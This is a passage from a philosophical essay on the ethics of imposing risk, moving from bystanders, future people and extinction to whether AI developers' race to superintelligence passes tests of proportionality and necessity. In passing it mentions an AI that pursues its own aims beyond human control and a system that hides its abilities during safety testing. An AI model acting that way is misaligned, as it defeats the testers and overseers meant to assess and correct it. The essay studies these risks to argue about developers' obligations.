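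When the benefits go to other people, the *ex ante* view can protect bystanders too little. On the earlier weights, a broken rib counts as 2 units, while a one-in-a-million chance of death counts as 0.0001, or 0.0003 if tripled. If different people's objections can't be added together, the government would be allowed to expose ten million residents to this risk, with ten expected deaths, to spare one farm worker a broken rib. Contractualists can reply that they judge general principles, not single acts, and that a principle letting anyone impose such risks to protect a rib would soon make the total risk to each resident serious. This reply is weaker when hardly anyone will ever be in a position to repeat the act.

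The *ex post* view has the opposite problem. If the spray would spare every resident a day of fever, the government may not use it, because the people it kills have a much stronger objection to spraying than anyone else has to a day of fever. The same reasoning seems to forbid air travel, which benefits millions of people slightly and occasionally kills someone on the ground. The *ex post* view also makes necessity very demanding. If the government could switch to a harmless spray by charging each resident $50, it would have to, because nobody's $50 matters as much as a death. The *ex ante* view probably wouldn't require the switch, since most residents would rather keep their $50 than avoid a one-in-a-million risk.

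Frick has to explain why a government may not choose ten residents by lottery and kill them in medical experiments that benefit everyone, even though the lottery could give each resident prospects as good as the spraying does. He answers that a plan must be justifiable to each person at every stage. Once the government has drawn the lots, it would have to kill ten identified people who now have nothing to gain. Spraying has no such stage if nobody can tell in advance who is vulnerable. But if a cheap blood test would reveal this, the government shouldn't be able to avoid the stricter standard by refusing to test people. Necessity would require the government to find the vulnerable residents and move them out of the city before spraying.

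### People whose existence depends on the choice

Some of the people an act endangers may not have been born yet, but this doesn't in itself weaken their protection. If a man buries a bomb with a hundred-year fuse under a playground, the children it kills will have rights when it explodes, and he will have violated those rights.

The test is harder to apply when the act also determines who is born. This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. If a couple had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A major policy changes whom people meet and when they have children, so after a few generations the people alive may be entirely different from those who would otherwise have existed.

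Bowen and Goodrich adapt one of Parfit's cases. Alma can deplete the world's resources or conserve them. Depleting them makes life slightly better for a century and much worse several centuries later, though people's lives will still be worth living. Her choice also determines which people will exist then. If she depletes the resources, the people living in the poorer world would never have existed otherwise, so she has not made them worse off, and it is hard to say whom she has wronged.

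The philosopher David Boonin defends the conclusion that Alma does nothing wrong, which Bowen and Goodrich consider the least credible response. Other philosophers try to identify a victim. Some think a person can be harmed by being put in a bad state, even if they would otherwise not have existed. Bowen and Goodrich reply that people in the depleted world might have fewer good things in their lives without being in any bad state. Contractualists such as Rahul Kumar and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns think that duties to future people don't depend on which individuals come to exist, so whoever lives in the depleted world can complain. Bowen and Goodrich reply that contractualism faces objections of its own and that people who reject it have no reason to accept this solution.

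A victim is easier to find if Alma's choice will kill people. Suppose depletion would leave behind a poison that kills people centuries later, at the age of 40. They have good lives, and they would not have existed if she had conserved. On balance she hasn't made them worse off, but she has plausibly still infringed their right not to be killed. Bowen's *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging* examines other cases in which somebody seems to violate a right against harm without doing any harm. The victims might be glad that she depleted, but benefiting from an act isn't consenting to it. If this is right, a lesser-evil standard can protect them as fully as it protects Billy.

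Bowen and Goodrich accept that Alma wrongs nobody in the original case, but think her choice is wrong for other reasons. The most obvious is the impersonal reason that the world goes worse if the people in it have worse lives, even if it isn't worse for any of them. They conclude that Alma is liable to some harm to stop her.

To show that this is a liability justification and not a lesser-evil one, they imagine that someone can stop Alma either by harming her or by harming an uninvolved woman, Bea, whose injury would startle Alma into stopping. If both harms needed a lesser-evil justification, there would be no reason to prefer harming Alma, and we would have to harm Bea if that did slightly less damage. That seems clearly wrong. This might be because harming Bea uses her injury as a means, so they also imagine a bomb that will stop the depletion and injure one of the two women as a side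 effect. We should still aim it so that it injures Alma. Alma also does not seem to be owed compensation afterwards.

This makes Alma liable but doesn't determine how much force she is liable to. The limit normally depends on how badly an attacker threatens to treat the victim, and here there is no victim. Bowen and Goodrich admit that it is puzzling how to compare the fairness of harming a particular person with an impersonal improvement in future lives.

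### Extinction

People in the depleted world can point to their poor living conditions, but after extinction there will be nobody to make the complaint, so the contractualist solution doesn't help. Nor does the view that bad states are harms, since nobody will be in a bad state. If the extinction is violent, the people who die in it have the usual rights, but nobody else ever comes to exist and suffer a loss.

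Parfit argued that a war that kills everyone would be far worse than one that kills 99% of people, and that this difference is greater than the difference between peace and a war that kills 99%. If only the victims' rights mattered, the last 1% of deaths would be no worse than any other 1%. To agree with Parfit, we need a reason that doesn't depend on what we owe the victims, such as the value of the future lives and achievements that extinction would prevent.

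Bowen and Goodrich list causing extinction among the acts that may be wrong without wronging anyone. They expect most readers to agree that a woman who chooses to cause it would be liable to defensive harm, but they don't argue for this at length. Their view applies most clearly where nobody dies, for example if she is about to make everyone infertile without their noticing. Even then, many people would have a complaint about losing the chance to have children.

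The bystander's multiplier depends on a right, and people who never exist have no rights, so the loss of their lives can count at most at face value. This may not matter much for very large losses. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people now alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If harm to bystanders counts triple, someone would have to avert more than 24,000 deaths to justify taking this risk. If 800 billion people would otherwise live in the future, and their lives count at face value, the same risk adds an expected loss of 800,000 lives.

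But anyone who counts those lives has to count them on both sides. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would then be worth 808,000 lives, which would justify killing nearly 270,000 innocent people today as a side effect. One way to avoid this is to hold that the loss of future lives is a reason not to cause extinction but can't override anybody's rights. This is more plausible if creating people is like conferring a benefit, since McMahan thinks conferring benefits does less to justify harm than preventing harms does. Bowen and Goodrich don't go this far. They allow that a large enough impersonal gain could justify harming someone who isn't liable. But on their view the distinction between Alma and Bea still applies. Someone who is wrongly about to cause extinction may be liable to defensive force, while an uninvolved person harmed in stopping her keeps the bystander's protection.

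Frowe's account of risk gives a separate reason to treat extinction differently from car accidents. She permits risky activities partly because the people who take the risks can pay for the damage or bear defensive harm themselves. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or be paid. So even a careful risk-taker who sincerely promised to do so could not meet her condition.

The necessity constraint can cover the unborn even if they have no rights, because impersonal reasons can make one way of reaching an end morally better than another. If two methods would produce the same benefit and require the same sacrifice, but one carries a lower risk of extinction, the riskier one is unnecessary. When the safer method requires a greater sacrifice, the constraint protects the unborn less than it protects bystanders. If each life the unborn would lose counts as 100 units and each bystander's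 death as 300, people would have to sacrifice three times as much to spare a bystander as to allow someone to exist who otherwise might not.

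## Which standard applies to the risks of AI development

The heads of the leading AI companies have said publicly that the technology they are building could wipe out humanity. One worry is that an AI far more capable than people might pursue its own aims and that nobody could stop it. Developers usually say they are building it anyway because advanced AI could prevent other terrible harms, for example by curing diseases, and because more reckless developers will carry on if careful ones stop. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives both reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless.

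Both reasons have the form of a lesser-evil justification, because they defend a risk on the grounds that it averts a greater harm. Whether they succeed depends partly on who bears the risk and what rights those people still have. The question here is what developers owe the people they endanger, which is separate from what anyone may do to developers.

### Who bears the risk

Suppose a rival is about to recklessly release a dangerous system. The rival may then be liable to some defensive harm, as Andy is. But if a careful developer builds its own system first and that system goes wrong, it could kill eight billion people, nearly all of whom have never worked on AI. The rival's responsibility takes away only the rival's rights, so it doesn't make the public liable to harm. The deaths the rival would cause still count among the harms averted, as part of a lesser-evil justification for endangering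 the public.

The same is true of people in a rival state. Liability applies to individuals, and a nurse in Shanghai is no more responsible for Chinese AI policy than a nurse in Ohio is for Anthropic's. If the Shanghai nurse's government is authoritarian, she has even less influence over it. She may also have less to gain, because the country that leads in AI may get more than its share of the benefits.

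Users are a little harder to classify, because they benefit from AI systems and often pay for them. But using a chatbot is not consenting to a risk of human extinction, any more than boarding a plane is consenting to be shot down by the air force. The German Constitutional Court called the idea that passengers consent to this a preposterous fiction. One might argue that subscribers are liable because they help to fund the danger, like the people who each poured a litre of water into the bath, but most subscribers don't know that they are contributing to a threat, if they are. If Joseph and Pummer are right about how people lose their protection, even a responsible subscriber would be liable only to harm that averts the threat they contributed to, and an AI catastrophe would not avert it.

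Future people have threatened nobody and can't consent to the risk. Those whom a catastrophe would kill plausibly have the same rights as anyone else, even if AI development affects which people are born. Preventing people from existing infringes nobody's rights, so the lives they would have had count at most at face value, with no extra weight for infringed rights.

So nobody in these groups is liable, and developers need a lesser-evil justification for endangering them. It is less clear how much the risk to them should weigh, because most of them might also benefit.

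### Treating the public as bystanders

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares releasing a powerful AI to a stunt in a taxi. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to rise for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and you would refuse. He then considers Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5, which had not yet come out.

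Häggström mentions three differences between the taxi driver's jump and Altman's release, and thinks they all call for more restraint from Altman. We know the odds of the jump but not of the release. Far more is at stake in the release. The taxi driver also asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked almost none of the eight billion people he might be endangering.

The higher stakes are less decisive than Häggström suggests, because the possible benefits of AI are also far greater than saving five minutes. He replies that the harm would still be many orders of magnitude worse than the intended outcome is good. That is plausible for a useful commercial product, but not for a system that would cure most diseases. The passengers would also benefit from the jump, by saving five minutes. The ship's crew are more like Billy, because the car might land on them and they have nothing to gain from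 the jump.

Because the odds are unknown, someone has to bear the burden of proof, and Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything. He argues that their safety tests can't show this, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a system will meet, a capable system might hide its abilities during testing, and the testers have to run the system before they know whether it is safe to run. Physicists faced a similar problem when they tested the first atomic bomb in 1945. Three of them had studied whether it might ignite the atmosphere. They thought this very unlikely but couldn't rule it out, and the test went ahead. Their report, dated 1946, still recommended further work. The people in charge of the test didn't know, as we do now, that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

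Developers' estimates of the risk have been high. Häggström reports that in 2023 Amodei put it at 10 to 25%. If bystanders' deaths count triple, a programme with a 10% chance of killing everyone has to reduce the risk of death from other causes by more than 30 percentage points. If they count more than four times over, no programme with a 25% chance of killing everyone could pass, because it would have to reduce that other risk by more than 100 percentage points.

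Risks also accumulate. If a 2% chance of extinction is acceptable for one release, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be acceptable for the next release, or for each release by a competitor. If these risks are independent, the chance that humanity survives falls below one half at the 35th release. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that if it is reasonable to risk extinction once, it will be reasonable again and again until extinction is almost certain, so we have to refuse from the start. The post allows exceptions where AI would lower the total risk of extinction or prevent something even worse.

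A commenter on the post replies that developers hope a safe and very capable AI would end the danger, so that nobody would have to draw from the urn again. This is a good reply for the system that ends the danger, if there is one, but not for the releases before it, each of which adds risk without ending the race. A developer should therefore apply the test to its whole programme, since 35 releases could each be proportionate but together be more likely than not to kill everyone.

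### Treating the public as beneficiaries

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *Should GPT exist?* in 2023, while he was working on AI safety at OpenAI. In it, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%.

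Häggström presents the 2% as a risk to accept in return for AI's help against other threats to humanity. Aaronson hopes for that help too, but he raises it separately, and the 2% is the risk he would accept in return for knowledge. The difference matters to a lesser-evil justification because preventing a harm usually does more to justify harming people than providing a benefit does. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, which is a lot to risk for a theory of quantum gravity. The 2% is also Aaronson's own figure, and the risk would fall on people with no interest in physics.

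Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his earlier warnings about AI, makes a much stronger case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die fairly soon unless something changes. An AI that greatly outperformed people at medical research might change that.

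His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would reduce their mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, launching it increases life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below 97%. If the gain were only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

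We can add a bystander's multiplier to this model by tripling the 40 years that each person would lose in a catastrophe:

| Life expectancy if the launch succeeds | Highest acceptable risk, multiplier 1 | Highest acceptable risk, multiplier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 14% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 92% |

The multiplier hardly matters when the benefit is large enough, so someone who finds a 92% risk absurd must object to something else in the model, perhaps the way it counts extra years. Most people would agree that dying at 40 is a harm, but it is less obvious that someone who dies at 90 has suffered the loss of another thousand years. If gaining those years is a benefit rather than the prevention of a harm, it does much less to justify killing anyone. Bostrom considers and rejects a related view, that a life is complete at around 70. He thinks this view appeals to us largely because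 old age now brings illness and loneliness.

The simple model also compares only two options, launching immediately and never launching, so it tests proportionality but not necessity. Bostrom's later models compare different launch dates. In many of them, the best plan is to reach the required capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it, because he expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the real system. So even if bystanders get no special weight, a developer that could pause and didn't would often fail the necessity test.

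These models may also overstate how many people would die during a delay. They give everyone a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, roughly three times the actual rate, since 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and we care only about how many people now alive survive the launch. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk to below about 18% on Bostrom's rate, or to 19.3% on the actual rate.

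The benefits are also unequal. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. If a successful launch added 20 years of life, it would raise the life expectancy of an 80-year-old with eight years left at any risk below 71%. For a child with 70 years left, the limit is 22%. A launch at a 50% risk would therefore raise the 80-year-old's life expectancy but greatly lower the child's, so the child would be running the risk for other people's sake. Bostrom uses this inequality to argue for speed, because the people with the most to gain are often the worst off.

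The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), takes the opposite view of a similar trade-off. If AI could double life expectancy but might kill everyone or end democracy, he would rather find the cure for cancer a little later and spend the time learning to control AI. He also describes the risk as an externality, a harm that companies profit from ignoring because everyone else bears it.

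Bostrom does not present his results as policy. He considers only people who are already alive and leaves future generations for later work. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom writes that he wouldn't argue that this standpoint is the correct one. His models show that taking a large risk can be in people's interests, but not that someone else may take it for them. A surgeon may not operate on a heart patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably extend her life.

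### Asking the public

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström recognises in his earlier paper that asking everyone for consent leads to a dilemma, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has described. If each person has a veto, one refusal among eight billion stops the project, and the same rule would have stopped much of the technology that made people richer. If nobody has a veto, people can't opt out, so Hansson thinks it is wrong to call the result informed consent.

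Häggström therefore asks for collective consent. In 2025 he called for elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and added that the world had no such elections. In his reply to Bostrom, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

A majority can't waive the minority's rights, just as a bystander who accepts the risk from a grenade can't accept it for the woman next to him. The best argument for a vote is that whatever the world does about AI will bind everybody, including people who disagree. A ban, for example, would bind the patients whom AI might have cured, and Aaronson asks by what right anyone would take the technology away. Since people can't each choose for themselves, a vote at least gives everyone an equal say in a decision that somebody will make anyway.

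Existing democracies don't give everyone at risk a say. American voters can regulate the American companies, but they are at most about 4% of the people at risk. Children and people not yet born can't vote. Voters also can't easily become well informed about a technology that changes every few months. Amodei agrees that society must have a say in how people use AI, and counts time for public debate as one advantage of slowing down. If developers owe people a say, a slower programme has a benefit that a comparison of deaths leaves out.

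Opinion polls are a poor substitute for a vote, but they are some evidence of what people would say if asked. Häggström cites press reports from 2023 and 2025 of polls that he thinks point to a silent majority, at least in the West, for slowing the race to superintelligence. This counts against any claim that the public has tacitly agreed to the race. But we can't infer from this what probability of catastrophe people would accept, or in return for what, and most people live outside the West. Häggström guesses that most ordinary people would react with disbelief if someone offered them a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse. A pollster could test this guess.

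### A fast programme and a slower one

Suppose a developer can choose between two programmes. The faster one has a 2% chance of killing everyone and reduces everyone's risk of death from other causes, including a rival's AI, by 7 percentage points. The slower one has a 1% chance of killing everyone and reduces the risk from other causes by 5 points. These invented figures show how much depends on the standard.

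| Multiplier | Fast: weighted risk, against 7 averted | Slower: weighted risk, against 5 averted | Extra weighted risk of going fast, against 2 averted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Fast passes |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | Fast is proportionate but unnecessary |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | Fast is disproportionate, slower passes |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | Both are disproportionate |

With a multiplier of 3, the fast programme averts more harm than it risks, even after weighting. The developer still has to choose the slower one, because going fast adds 3 points of weighted risk and averts only 2 more points of harm. The exception is if the constraint stops applying once an act passes the threshold. The extra risk would then count as 1 point, and the developer could choose the fast programme.

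If everyone gets an equal share of the protection, though, any multiplier above 1 is hard to defend. The fast programme raises each person's chance of survival by 5 percentage points, and the slower one raises it by 4. Counting the risk triple would favour the slower programme and leave everyone with worse prospects for the sake of their own rights. The standard for beneficiaries seems right here, although nobody has asked these people whether they accept the risk.

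Suppose that the fast programme's additional benefits are expensive treatments that reach only half the world. People in that half get 12 points of protection from the fast programme and 8 from the slower one, while everyone else gets 2 points from either. The averages are still 7 and 5. The poorer half would run an extra 1% risk entirely for the benefit of others, like the city residents whom the government sprayed to protect farm workers. They have a bystander's complaint about the extra risk, even though the programme as a whole does not worsen their chances. If we apply a multiplier only to them, the fast programme fails whenever the multiplier is above 3.

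It therefore seems wrong to apply one standard to the whole public. People keep a bystander's protection against any additional risk that they neither benefit from nor agree to. This protection may cover many more people when the question is how fast to develop AI than when it is whether to develop it at all.

Refusals could make the test harder to pass. Parry holds that benefits to people who refuse protection don't count towards justifying harm to others. Suppose the protection is equal again, but 60% of people don't want anyone to run this risk on their behalf. Only 2.8 of the fast programme's 7 points of protection still count. If the risk counts triple for those who refuse and at face value for the rest, it comes to 4.4 points, so the programme is clearly disproportionate. The slower programme narrowly fails too, with 2.2 points of weighted risk against 2 points of protection. Critics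 of Parry will object, as they did in Rafi's case, that the lives saved are just as real whether or not people wanted to be saved.

If future people count, it matters what the other risks are. If they are cancer and heart disease, both programmes accept a risk of extinction in return for fewer ordinary deaths. The faster programme would then avert 160 million more expected deaths among people alive today. But if 800 billion people would otherwise live in the future, its extra 1% risk of extinction would also mean 8 billion fewer expected future lives. Even if each future life counts for only a tenth as much as a present one, the slower programme is better. If the other risks are also risks of extinction, however, future people gain from the faster programme too. Bostrom expects such risks to grow as other technologies advance, while a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of accumulating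 risks thinks that nothing except AI is likely to cause literal extinction for decades. If the commenter is right, future people have little to gain from speed.

### Whether a slower programme is available

The developer in the example could choose the slower programme. Real developers often say they have no such choice, because others would overtake them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, puts the burden of proof on the developers, arguing that anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason.

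In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people have signed. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and political tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

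The letter is good evidence that an enforceable worldwide slowdown isn't available today. It is weaker evidence that a single company can't slow down, because a company can be under pressure not to slow down and still be able to. A company that slowed down would lose money, but in the example each percentage point of risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and no plausible loss of revenue outweighs that. A loss of influence is more relevant, because the total risk might rise if a careful company slows down and a reckless one takes the lead.

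Amodei himself wrote in September 2026 that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published that November. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that it is possible to build it safely. He also objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because he thinks developers and governments can make the risk very small with the right choices. This is a fair objection to examples with fixed percentages, but it makes the necessity test more important. If the risk depends on how developers build AI, they have to defend how they build it as well as the decision to build it.

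Amodei proposes a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

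Forecasters think these measures would gain much less time than he wants. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives.

| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
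|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | None given |
| 14-day wait, for every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait, for every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 months later | Superintelligence 126 days later (60-day wait) |

The delays are short because research continues in the meantime. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers barred from using the newest model can still use the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates rely on the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland suspects that the figure of 2–3 days is slightly too low. That figure also leaves out a possible benefit of the delay, which is that Anthropic may train the model under better security than it would have had in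 November. But if the estimates are roughly right, a company that takes these steps is still running something close to the fast programme.

Häggström (2026) in effect makes a necessity objection in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that developers are six generations of models away from losing control, so a 14-day delay for each generation would give humanity another 84 days. He would welcome that if the only alternative were full speed, but Amodei has plenty of other options, including giving up the project. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do.

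That principle is convincing if stopping would delay the catastrophe, which Amodei disputes. But a company could pause conditionally instead of racing or stopping for good. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) describes a pause in which one company stops capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if nobody follows. Lifland proposes that the United States similarly pause now, try hard to reach an agreement with China, and resume as slowly as it safely could if China insisted on racing.

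A conditional pause can be worth trying even if it will probably fail. In the example with a multiplier of 3, the slower programme averts 2 more points than it risks, and the fast one only 1 more. Suppose a successful pause moves everyone to the slower programme, while a failed pause makes the outcome 0.2 points worse because the careful company loses some of its lead. The pause is then worth trying if its chance of success is more than one in six. Irving admits that a pause would be hard to carry out, since the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether others were following.

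The writer Scott Alexander wants to keep another option open. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the more careful companies would build as large a lead as they could, use it to make their most powerful system safe, and release the system just before their rivals caught up. Buterin objects that more aggressive advocates of speed already recommend this when they say to accelerate because we are the good guys. The plan also requires a lead that the careful companies may not have. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post, CA23 (2026) estimates that Anthropic would have a usable lead of less than a month.

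### Pleading a race that one helped to create

Critics have cited the developers' own warnings in objecting to their conduct. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026) reports that it soon had more than 1,000 signatories. The signatories complain that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and they reject what they call its attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good. That month, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic and four other developers to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies'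 own leaders.

The warnings show that developers can't plead ignorance. But developers can consistently take a known risk to avert a greater one. Victor also knows that his grenade may hit Billy. The signatories don't compare Anthropic's options, so their statement leaves the question of necessity open. A court could also decide a case about business practices without deciding what developers morally owe the public.

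A better objection is that developers created the emergency themselves. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and that the founders of Anthropic and later xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each new company could cite the existing ones as its reason for joining, and its entry gave them another reason to hurry.

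Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field, but he argues that Anthropic makes AI safer overall than it would be without the company, by publishing its safety methods and showing that careful practices can succeed commercially. He asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in it. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, agrees that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. If Amodei is right, Anthropic is more like someone who brings a Taser to a fight that had already started than like Victor leaving his at home. But nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, and Amodei has an interest in the answer because he runs the company.

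If a developer did make the race worse, as the critics claim, then on the historical view of necessity a rival who is also racing can't hold that against the developer, but the public can, because the public did nothing to cause the race. Article 25, the rule for states, would bar the plea of necessity altogether.

That rule seems too strict here. Victor's negligence counts against harming Billy for Victor's own sake, but the people a developer endangers are largely the people it claims to protect. If its work lowers the total risk, making it stop as a penalty for its past conduct would harm them again. The camper who carelessly started a forest fire is a better comparison. He may burn down the cabin to save the village, but he is still accountable for starting the fire.

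A developer in this position owes the public more than an uninvolved one would. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (2026) says he isn't sure whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you could do it more safely than others, but he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and it now gives outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. Those sacrifices count in its favour, but it raised more than $81 billion from its share sale, so it can afford larger ones. It would also have to try options such as a conditional pause before it could tell the public that the race had left it no choice.
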